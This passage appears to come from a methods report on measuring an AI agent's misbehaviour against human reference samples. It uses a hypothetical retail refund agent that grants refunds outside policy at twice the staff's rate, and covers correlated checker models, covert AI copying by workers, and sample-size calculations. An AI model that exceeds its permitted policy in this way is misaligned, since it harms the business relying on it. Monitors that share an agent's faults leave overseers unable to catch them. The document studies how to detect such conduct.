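0.04 × 0.08 + 0.56 × √(0.04 × 0.96 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.033.

The checker would repeat about 1,650 of the refund agent's 2,000 mistakes in a month and expose about 350. The retailer would also have to read about 2,350 disagreements in which only the checker was wrong. If the agent's and checker's errors were independent, the checker would expose 1,840 of the agent's mistakes. The correlation between their errors could differ from that between judges' errors on a benchmark.

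Still, the second model exposed 350 mistakes, far more than the 12 that the workers exposed in their 400 requests, so it is much better for finding individual bad refunds to correct. It is much worse for estimating how often the agent errs. Counting only the mistakes it exposed would put the agent's error rate at 0.7% of requests, when the true rate is 4%, and checking more requests would not fix this. The workers exposed three quarters of the agent's mistakes in the requests they handled, so their small sample gives a closer estimate of 3%.

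Adding more models as judges helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more independent when they mixed strong and weak models. The errors of leading models and small, freely downloadable ones correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

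It is unclear whether people's errors are more independent than those of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three older models on 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, it cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from a 2014 paper. The gap is large, but the comparison is loose because the human figures come from different questions. A surprising event counts as an error for everyone who considered it unlikely, so the choice of questions affects the correlation among any group of forecasters. Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters had been too high or too low on much the same topics as the models. This suggests that models may have learned some of their biases from people, although the result rests on only five topics.

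Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. The retailer's 400 requests could serve as that set, once someone has settled the correct decision in each case. The second model could then check the other 49,600 requests, and the retailer would know roughly what errors that model was missing.

| Yardstick | Deviations it can reveal | Deviations it cannot reveal |
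|---|---|---|
| Human reference sample | Frequent differences from staff, including where the policy gives no rule | Faults that workers share; most rare deviations; hidden steps, unless the retailer logs the workers' steps too |
| Written rules | Breaches of a known rule on any logged task, however rare | Conduct that no rule covers; actions missing from the log |
| The agent's own past | Sudden changes, for example after an update | Faults present from the first day; slow drift, if the baseline moves |
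| Other models | Mistakes that the second model does not repeat, on any task | Mistakes that both models make |

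## Whether workers can still do the tasks without AI

A worker who asks a chatbot for the answer may repeat the agent's faults, even without seeing the agent's decisions, because the chatbot may use the same model. The case for using human work as the reference therefore depends on whether workers will do the tasks on their own and whether the retailer can tell if they did.

### How copied answers hide a fault

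Suppose the workers copy the model's answer in 30% of the 400 requests and decide the rest themselves. With the earlier rates of 2% for workers and 4% for the model, the expected human rate is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%.

The agent's rate is still 4%, so the visible gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4, which is harder to detect in a sample of this size. In general, if workers copy a share c of the answers, the gap shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size.

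Copying also removes disagreements. In the earlier example, 50 disagreements exposed 12 of the agent's 16 breaches. If workers copied 30% of the answers, the retailer would have about 35 disagreements and would find about 8 breaches.

These figures hold only if workers copy at random. Workers are probably more likely to ask the model for help with confusing requests, where it may also make more mistakes. If the copied 30% included half of the agent's refunds outside policy and half of the workers' own, the human rate would rise to 3% and the gap would fall to 1 point. Copying from another company's model would probably distort the comparison somewhat less.

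If the retailer knew that workers had copied exactly 30% of the answers at random, it could divide the 1.4 points by 0.7 to recover the true gap. In practice, it won't know how many answers they copied or for which requests.

### People who will not work without AI

Some people no longer want to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, encountered this in an experiment on how much AI speeds up programming. Starting in August 2025, it paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. When METR reported on the experiment in February 2026, it had data from 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks.

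In an earlier version of the study, from the first half of 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI. In the new data, the ten developers who returned took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most were missing. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably reduced participation, but it attributes most of the problem to developers' higher expectations of AI.

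More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Refusals like these change who a human reference sample represents, and the retailer can't tell in advance which way the result will move. Suppose again that five lax workers account for all the refunds outside policy. If those five refuse, the other 15 have a rate of 0%, and the agent's excess grows from 2 points to 4. If five of the careful workers refuse instead, the remaining 15 have a rate of 2.7%, and the agent looks better than it should.

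Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The retailer draws the requests itself, so its workers cannot keep any out of the draw, but they can skip the tedious ones. If they skip 80 of the 400 requests and those 80 contain half of the refunds outside policy, the agent's rate on the remaining 320 is 2.5% and the workers' is 1.25%, which shrinks the gap to 1.25 points. The retailer can notice this because it also has the agent's decisions on the skipped requests, where the agent's rate is 10%.

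Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when METR did not allow AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks. A refund worker who likewise finished none would leave 20 of the 400 requests undone. Giving those requests to colleagues would bring the sample back to 400, but the colleagues' habits would then count for more, and the sample would include no work from the worker who dropped out.

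METR's participants were volunteers who chose their own tasks. An employer can assign requests and pay for the time, so open refusal to work without AI should be rarer among refund staff. METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. But an employee who cannot refuse might still secretly use a chatbot.

### How often paid workers use AI

The best measurements of hidden AI use come from online platforms, such as Prolific, where researchers pay people to complete short tasks. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*). The workers donated their ChatGPT histories and Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Where a chat overlapped with a task, a language model judged whether ChatGPT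 had contributed to an answer.

Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Although 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, most did so rarely, and 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

If refund workers copied 1% of their answers, the gap would shrink only from 2 points to 1.98. One worker out of 20 copying every answer would have a somewhat larger effect, raising the human rate to 2.1%.

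The true figure could be higher, because the histories covered only ChatGPT and about three quarters of these workers also used another AI service more than once a month. The figure for Prolific as a whole could be lower, because everyone in the group regularly used ChatGPT. AI use was more common in longer and better-paid submissions, which suggests that people may be more inclined to use AI in real jobs than in short surveys.

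Studies of single tasks with written answers have found more AI use. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, analyzed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants from mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Copying from a model moves the human rate toward the model's, whether the model does better or worse than people.

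In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in summer 2025. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk (84%), an older marketplace for small online jobs. The groups are small, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

Older estimates were often higher than the recent ones for Prolific. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarize texts, and a survey by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants admitted using them. Chatbots are well suited to summarizing, so a high rate on that task is compatible with a low rate across all tasks.

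A retailer that hires online contractors also has to consider software that completes the whole task without a person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that researchers should distinguish this from people getting help from a chatbot, because full automation is much harder to do unnoticed on a managed platform. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific found likely non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific has a financial interest in that result, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify its detection tool. One co-author of the reply to Westwood also works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

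These figures all describe online workers, and the retailer's own staff could be quite different. Employees on company computers may have fewer chances to use an outside chatbot, but their ordinary software may include an AI assistant that suggests a decision. The retailer would have to switch that assistant off for the sampled requests.

### Why detection is difficult

Researchers rarely catch AI use when they review submissions. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same share as for other submissions. They paid for all 60 reviewed submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT despite a clear ban on AI in the instructions.

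Asking workers whether they used AI is not enough either. None of the 150 people Xu and Malkin recruited on Prolific admitted using it. Sehgal and colleagues separately surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. Among regular ChatGPT users, chat histories showed that 68% had done so.

Speed can also be a misleading sign of AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-generated text, 28 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of it. But the participants Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6, although this difference could be due to chance.

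Xu and Malkin had more success with a record of what people copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question. They could not confirm independently who had used AI, so the method's true accuracy is unknown. It would also help little with refunds, where a worker reads a chatbot's answer and then clicks "approve." About half of the assisted submissions in the ChatGPT histories involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for open-ended text does not cover.

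The retailer might instead look for workers who always agree with the agent. In the example, the workers disagreed with it on 50 of 400 requests, or 12.5%. A worker who copied every answer would never disagree in 20 requests. But a worker who answered independently and disagreed at the average rate would also never disagree about 7% of the time (0.875²⁰), so one or two of the 20 workers would probably look suspicious without having copied anything.

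Another approach is to add test requests on which the model makes an unusual choice. One of Xu and Malkin's questions, which asked for the shape of a red ball, worked roughly this way. Of the flagged participants, 80% answered "sphere" or "spherical," while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle." The retailer could add a few refund requests that the agent reliably gets wrong in a peculiar way and see who repeats the mistake. It would have to leave these requests out of the 400 it uses to calculate the human rate, since it did not draw them at random.

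### Keeping AI out of the sample

The simplest precaution is to ask workers not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, the number of flagged participants fell from 4 of 50 to none, which could be chance. On Mechanical Turk they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. A block can therefore replace copied answers with careless ones that are no better as a reference.

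Stricter control requires supervision. Xu and Malkin suggest locked-down browsers, like those some universities use for exams, and screen recording as a last resort. They tested neither, and a worker could get around both with a phone. The retailer can do better by having its staff do the sampled requests on site, on computers without access to a chatbot and with someone in the room.

Supervision may also bias the sample if it leads workers to reread the policy before each decision and grant fewer refunds outside it than usual. If their rate fell from 2% to 1%, the gap with the agent would grow from 2 points to 3, making the agent look worse than it should. The retailer can check for this if it has records of the same workers' decisions on similar requests from before they had AI tools.

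### Letting workers use AI

The alternative is to accept that people now work with AI and to use their AI-assisted work as the reference. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) does this to test how well models build AI agents for businesses. It has seven tasks, including building an agent that handles airline bookings, cancellations and refunds. Whoever builds the agent has to question a simulated business user to find out what the business needs.

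Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared these people's results with those of Opus 4.8 working alone. People had the higher average score on four tasks and the model on three. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.81 across the tasks.

That correlation may mean that the people mostly passed on the model's work, or it could reflect how hard the tasks were. Both the people and the model did badly on a banking task, for example. Comparing them with people who had no AI would help separate the two explanations, but the study did not include such a group.

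The people did differ from the model in one respect, uncovering 83% of the business user's requirements compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 on its own. They typically went back to the user more than 20 times. A human reference can therefore reveal some differences even when people use the same model as the agent, particularly in steps they do themselves. With only two attempts per task, the scores are weak evidence of how people with AI generally perform.

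A refund worker might likewise use an assistant to summarize a customer's order history and then decide alone. The decision would still be mostly independent, unless the summary left out something important. It would be much less independent if the worker asked the assistant whether to pay the refund. If the retailer allows AI, it should record which model each worker used and for which steps, and preferably supply an assistant built on a different model from the agent's.

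Whether the retailer should let workers use AI for the sample depends on what it wants to know. If its staff would use AI anyway, a sample of decisions they made with AI shows how replacing them with the agent would change the number of refunds outside policy. That sample is a poor way to find faults in the model, because workers may accept the same faulty answers from their assistant. To find those faults, the retailer needs at least some decisions that people made without AI.

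The retailer could get both by randomly assigning 200 of the 400 requests to supervised work without AI and the other 200 to normal working conditions. If workers under normal conditions copied 30% of their answers from AI, the retailer would expect about 4 refunds outside policy in the supervised half and 5 in the other half. It couldn't detect the copying from such a small difference, so it would need a much larger sample or a record of how the workers used AI.

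## How much human performance varies

Workers who decide without AI still decide differently from one another. How much they differ determines whether an agent that grants 4% of refunds outside policy would stand out among them.

### Where the variation comes from

Some workers are stricter than their colleagues month after month, which is between-worker variation. A worker may also be more generous on some days than on others. Some requests tempt almost everyone to pay. The coders who check each decision against the policy also make mistakes, which can look like differences in behavior.

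A simple model adds these effects together. When worker i handles request k on day t, the result is

y = μ + wᵢ + dᵢₜ + cₖ + e.

Here μ is the average over all workers and requests, wᵢ is the worker's lasting difference from that average, dᵢₜ is the effect of the day, cₖ is the effect of the request, and e is coding error plus anything the other terms leave out. If these effects are unrelated, their variances add up to the total:

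σ²(total) = σ²(worker) + σ²(day) + σ²(request) + σ²(error).

The intraclass correlation is the worker's share of that total:

ICC = σ²(worker) / σ²(total).

It is 0 if it makes no difference who handles a request, and 1 if nothing else makes a difference.

For a behavior that either happens or doesn't, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. At 2%, this is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Suppose again that five of the 20 workers grant refunds outside policy in 8% of cases and the other 15 never do. The variance between workers is then 0.25 × 0.06² + 0.75 × 0.02² = 0.0012, and the intraclass correlation is about 0.06. The correlation is low even though five people account for every refund outside policy, because those five still follow policy in 92% of cases. Knowing who handled a case therefore does little to predict how it was decided.

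The model doesn't account for how a worker's strictness may vary with the type of case. A worker might be strict about late returns and lax about damaged goods, and if the two canceled out, this would not show up as a lasting difference between workers.

Each of the retailer's 400 requests was handled once by one worker, so the retailer can tell only whether workers' rates differ by more than chance. Measuring the other sources of variation requires some repetition.

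| Source of variation | How the retailer can measure it |
|---|---|
| Worker | Assign many requests at random to each worker |
| Day | Give a worker the same request again some weeks later |
| Request | Give the same request to several workers |
| Coding | Have two coders check the same decision |

Scoring error can be large even among people with relevant skills. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had people score solutions to programming problems. Scores from different contractors correlated at only 50% to 60%, while scores from people who maintained the code correlated at 88% to 91%.

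Suppose the retailer's coders wrongly flag 1% of the decisions that followed policy. That adds about 4 false breaches to each group of 400 decisions, so the workers' count rises from 8 to 12 and the agent's from 16 to 20. The gap is still about 2 percentage points, because the coders treat both groups alike, but the agent's rate appears to be 1.7 times the workers' instead of twice as high.

### How much professionals disagree

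Managers can greatly overestimate how consistent their staff are. A noise audit measures consistency by having several professionals judge the same cases independently. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes one at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same customers. The company's executives expected any two underwriters' premiums for a customer to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, as when one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700.

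This kind of audit measures total disagreement. Two underwriters may differ because one always charges more, because they see this particular customer differently, or because one is having a bad day. To separate these causes, the company would need many judgments from each underwriter, including some repeat judgments of the same case.

Disagreement also depends heavily on the task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used 20 datasets in which at least three people had labeled each item. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human agreement ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. It was mostly below 0.2 when people said which machine-generated output they preferred, and between 0.2 and 0.6 for many judgments about irony, safety or morality.

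A single figure for "human variation" would therefore be of little use to the retailer. Its workers may agree almost perfectly on whether a return arrived within 30 days, but disagree about whether a loyal customer deserves an exception. The retailer should measure variation separately for each behavior it counts.

### What happened when METR timed people

METR wanted to express the abilities of AI systems in terms of human working time, so Kwa and colleagues timed people attempting the same software tasks as the AI agents. The study used more than 800 of these human attempts, or baselines, totaling 2,529 hours.

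Of these, 249 were attempts at tasks lasting seconds, and 236 succeeded. Most of the longer tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The rest came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research. The people who attempted the longer tasks worked professionally in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of experience on average. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

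For the HCAST tasks it used, METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. It excluded failures, attempts at other tasks, and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Elsewhere the paper compares the same 286 successes with 558 total attempts, which include RE-Bench, so it doesn't give a single clear success rate.

The times were roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. In such a distribution, taking twice the typical time is about as common as taking half of it. METR summarized the times for each task with the geometric mean, which gives very slow attempts less weight than the ordinary average does. For three workers who take 3, 6 and 12 minutes, the geometric mean is 6 minutes and the ordinary average is 7. The retailer could use the geometric mean too if it compares how long its workers and its agent spend on a request.

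#### Failures that came from the pay scheme

METR paid contractors bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than others. A contractor who got stuck could therefore earn more by making a quick guess, or by giving up and starting another task. Other contractors lacked the expertise for a task or stopped for no clear reason. Kwa and colleagues think a substantial fraction of the failures had causes like these, which would not apply to an AI system.

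Kwa and colleagues measured AI models mainly by their 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. They also calculated this figure for people. Because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, the researchers expected a human horizon of around eight hours, but it was about 1.5 hours.

They consider that figure artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with the models' horizons. Anyone who made that comparison would conclude that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, had already overtaken experienced professionals.

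A retailer that paid its workers per finished request would risk the same problem. The workers might skim the files, and some of their refunds outside policy would then be due to haste. Paying their usual hourly wage would bring the sample closer to ordinary work.

#### A contributor's criticism

METR calculated task lengths only from successful attempts, which made difficult tasks look shorter than they were. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, particularly for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

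*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a blog post by someone who wrote one of the tasks, explains how strong the effect could be. METR mostly stopped people after eight hours, so only the quick successes count. A task that takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would therefore get about the same recorded time as one that takes 1 to 100 hours.

The contributor trusted METR's estimates even less. METR had no human baseline for 21 tasks and estimated their times instead. The contributor's task was one of these, and the main evidence for its estimate was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

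But when the contributor removed all the estimated tasks and repeated the analysis, the trend in AI performance hardly changed. In the comments, one author wished that METR had baselines for every task. Another was more confident that a trend exists than that the exact time horizons are correct.

That defense works for METR's main question, how fast AI systems were improving, because the growth rate stays the same if every task length is too short by the same factor. The retailer is comparing levels, 4% against 2%, so an error in the human figure changes its answer.

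#### Contractors and maintainers

Completion time also depended heavily on who did the work. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and the staff who maintained METR's code took to fix a few real problems in it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed changes before METR could use it.

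The contractors were often unfamiliar with the tools and techniques in the code. The AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. Only four of the problems had times for both groups, and one contractor worked on a slightly different version, so the exact ratios between the two groups' times are uncertain. But it is unsurprising that the contractors were slower, since the maintainers already knew the code.

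A retailer that hires temporary workers for the sample could likewise measure their unfamiliarity with its policy and software. In a review of 50 of METR's recordings, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which suggests how much this unfamiliarity might matter. The retailer could give new workers practice requests and leave those out of the results.

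METR also cautions that it had few attempts per task, that people's skills varied, and that it could not always match people to suitable tasks. A sample of refund work has some advantages over METR's because the work is more uniform and the retailer knows which staff normally do it.

### Whether the agent stands out among the workers

Medical researchers often compare one AI system with a handful of doctors. They want the result to hold for other doctors and patients, so some studies treat both the cases and the doctors who interpret the scans as random samples from larger groups.

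*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) compared an AI system from Google with six radiologists on 500 mammograms. The system separated cancers from healthy cases better than all six. But a seventh radiologist from the same population would also have come first about one time in seven. A ranking among so few people is weak evidence, so the analysis also has to consider how large the system's lead is and how much the radiologists differ.

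Crawford and Howell (1998) developed a test for a similar problem in neuropsychology, where researchers compare one patient with a small group of healthy people (*Comparing an Individual's Test Score Against Norms Derived from Small Samples*). Applied to an AI system, it is

t = (AI − mean) / (s√((n + 1)/n)).

The mean and the standard deviation s come from a sample of n people. The square root accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the mean from that sample. If the result is larger than chance would normally produce under a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, the AI's performance is unusual compared with that of people.

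For the refund example, assume an intraclass correlation of 0.1. Each worker handles 20 requests, so the observed rates have a standard deviation of

√(0.0196 × (0.1 + 0.9/20)) ≈ 0.053,

or 5.3 percentage points. With 20 workers and the usual 5% significance level, t has to exceed 2.09. The agent would therefore need a rate of about

2% + 2.09 × 5.3% × √(21/20) ≈ 13%

to stand out. At its actual rate of 4%, t is only about 0.4.

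A staff with roughly this spread might have one worker who grants 4 refunds outside policy, two who grant 2 each, and 17 who grant none. The first worker's rate is 20%, so a supervisor would hardly notice an agent with a rate of 4%, even though it would grant about 1,000 more such refunds a month than the staff would.

Part of the difficulty is the small number of requests per worker. Even if all 20 workers had the same long-run rate, chance would spread their observed rates by about 3 points, and the agent would need a rate of nearly 9% to stand out. Giving workers more requests does not solve the problem if their long-run rates differ. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and 200 requests per worker, the threshold would still be about 12%.

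These thresholds are approximate. The test assumes that workers' rates follow a bell curve, but a curve with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 5.3 points would put about a third of the workers below zero. In practice, many workers have a rate of zero and a few have much higher rates. The test also treats the agent's rate as if it came from 20 requests, when it comes from 400 and is more precise. The retailer should therefore look at the workers' individual rates as well as the value of t.

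### Whether the agent could take a worker's place

A different test asks whether an AI system agrees with a group of people at least as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for researchers who want a language model to replace annotators, the people who label or rate items for a study. It has five steps:

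1. At least three people and the AI label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the AI, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. The researcher counts how often the AI's share is at least as high as the person's, which gives a probability ρ(AI), and how often the person's is at least as high as the AI's, which gives ρ(person). Ties count toward both.
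4. A t-test checks whether ρ(AI) is greater than ρ(person) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the AI. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for online crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the models passed their test with some form of prompt. A model that always gave the majority answer would get the highest possible score, so the test rewards agreement with the group.

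The allowance makes the test poorly suited to rare behavior. Suppose three workers and the agent decide the same 100 requests. Each worker grants 2% of the requests outside policy, the agent grants 8% outside policy, and their mistakes fall on different requests. Because the workers nearly always agree, ρ(AI) and ρ(person) differ by about 6 points. The allowance for skilled annotators is 15 points, so the agent would usually pass even though it grants requests outside policy four times as often as each worker.

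Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for data in which some labels are much more common than others. The retailer would still have to reconsider ε. An agent's low cost may justify slightly worse labels in a research project, but it does not justify refunds outside policy.

The test also needs the same people to label every item, but the retailer's workers each handle different requests. A version by Omar and colleagues, who include the original test's three creators, removes this requirement. Each item still needs labels from at least three people, but they can be different people each time.

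The method repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the AI's label, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, the AI passes if the test shows that this loss is less than a tenth of the disagreement among people. For example, if human agreement is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, so the loss must be less than 0.04.

In simulations with 100 items, 88% of the AI systems that were more accurate than the simulated people passed the test, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With real data and a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Every model passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, and none passed on one about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90.

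The retailer could use this version by giving each of 100 requests to three workers, which would take 300 of its 400 human decisions. It would learn more about how much workers disagree but cover fewer requests.

When people disagree a lot, the comparisons in the original test become noisier and the AI is less likely to pass, while the newer version raises the permitted loss. Omar and colleagues found that a model giving random answers could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Neither version can detect a mistake that the people and the AI share.

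### What to report about the people

Readers could easily misread the METR results without knowing who took part and how METR paid them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers both. At a minimum, it requires a report that calls its participants experts to name their field and give their education or professional experience.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a report full credit only if it discloses anything about the recruitment that is likely to bias the group, such as drawing all the experts from one research group. The report should state how the testers motivated participants, how long a typical question took, and whether there were signs of poor effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also recommends using a statistical power calculation to choose the number of participants.

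A retailer could follow the same rules with few changes. It would report that 20 refund workers took part and explain how long they had been in the job, how it chose them, and whether any refused to work without AI. It would also give their pay and the time they had for each request.

The standard calls for a measure of uncertainty alongside the human result, but readers need to know what that measure describes. In one of its invented examples, 15 experts average 62%, and the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 51.7% to 72.3%. The interval doesn't show how widely individual scores vary, so a reader could be wrong to conclude that an AI system scoring 80% had beaten nearly all the experts.

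However, the interval describes uncertainty about the average. If the testers calculated it in the usual way from 15 individual scores, those scores would have a standard deviation of about 19 points. By Crawford and Howell's test, an AI system would then need to score 103% to stand out among these experts, so even a perfect score would not be enough.

The retailer can avoid this confusion by publishing each worker's count next to the average, without names. A list with one 4, two 2s and 17 zeros would show that one worker granted half of the refunds outside policy and that most of the staff granted none.

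## What a sample of a given size can detect

The workers granted 8 refunds outside policy in 400 requests, and the agent granted 16. That gap could be due to chance, because if both had a long-run rate of 3%, two samples of 400 would still differ by 8 or more refunds about one time in eight. This is more often than the one time in 20 allowed by the usual 5% significance level, so the retailer cannot yet conclude that its agent is laxer than its staff.

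The sample may be too small to detect a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that a comparison detects a difference of a given size if it exists. With true rates of 2% and 4% and 400 requests on each side, power is about 38%, so the retailer would miss the difference more often than not.

### Comparing two rates

The standard formula for the number of tasks needed on each side is

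n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. z₁ depends on how many false alarms the retailer accepts (1.96 at the 5% level), and z₂ depends on the power it wants (0.84 for 80%). The term in square brackets represents the chance variation in the two samples. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, halving that difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

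For rates of 2% and 4%, the result is

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140.

The retailer would need nearly three times as many requests as it has. But about two thirds of the chance variation comes from the agent's side, where more data are easy to get. If software can apply the refund policy to all 50,000 of the agent's decisions, the retailer knows the agent's rate for the month and can drop the agent's term:

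7.85 × 0.0196 / 0.02² ≈ 385.

If the policy requires human judgment, coders could check a larger sample of the agent's finished work. With 4,000 of the agent's decisions, the formula gives about 475 human tasks.

Rarer behavior requires far larger samples. To distinguish a violation rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, the retailer would need about 23,500 tasks on each side, or 7,800 human tasks if it already knew the agent's rate. The agent would be breaking policy twice as often as people, but a sample of 400 tasks would usually contain no violations by the workers and at most one or two by the agent.

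### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the number of refunds outside policy follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the number is small. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars, recommends this approximation only when more than 30 events are expected. The retailer can expect 8 refunds outside policy in 400 human tasks at a rate of 2%.

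The retailer can instead calculate the probabilities exactly. Suppose it knows that the agent's rate of granting refunds outside policy is 4%. If the workers had the same rate, their sample would contain 16 such refunds on average, with a 2.0% chance of 8 or fewer and a 4.0% chance of 9 or fewer. A 5% test allows 2.5% for each direction, so the retailer can declare the workers' rate lower only if it counts 8 or fewer.

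If the workers' true rate is 2%, the chance of counting 8 or fewer is 59%, and that is the sample's actual power. The formula would have put it at 81%. In the example the workers granted exactly 8, and a ninth would have made the result inconclusive.

| True human and AI rates | Tasks on each side, by formula | Human tasks if the AI's rate is known, by formula | The same, by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
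| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 385 | about 620 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 7,800 | about 12,400 |

The figures for two samples are more reliable because they involve more events. With 1,140 tasks on each side, the retailer can expect about 23 refunds outside policy from the workers and 46 from the agent. Fisher's exact test, a cautious method for comparing small counts, would need roughly 1,240 tasks on each side.

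A small sample can miss a large difference, so a non-significant result does not show that the agent matches people. To claim a match, the retailer would have to set a margin in advance, meaning the largest difference it would still count as a match.

### Several tasks from the same worker

All these figures assume that the human decisions are independent. In the retailer's sample, 20 workers made 20 decisions each, so one lax worker may have made several of the 8 refunds outside policy.

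The loss of information depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of variation that comes from who did the task. Suppose a worker handles m requests. Each result has variance σ², and any two results from the same worker correlate at ρ. The variance of the worker's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For independent results, the variance would be only mσ². The extra factor is the design effect:

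1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 requests per worker and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The retailer's 400 human decisions therefore carry as much information as about 138 independent ones (400 / 2.9). Even if the retailer knows the agent's rate, power falls from 81% to 39% by the formula, and from 59% to roughly 23% by the exact calculation.

The retailer can recover some of that power by using more workers. The table compares different arrangements. Its power values come from the formula, so they are all too high, but they rank the arrangements correctly.

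| Workers | Requests each | Total requests | Equivalent independent requests | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 138 | 39% |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 163 | 45% |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 191 | 51% |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 211 | 54% |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 308 | 71% |

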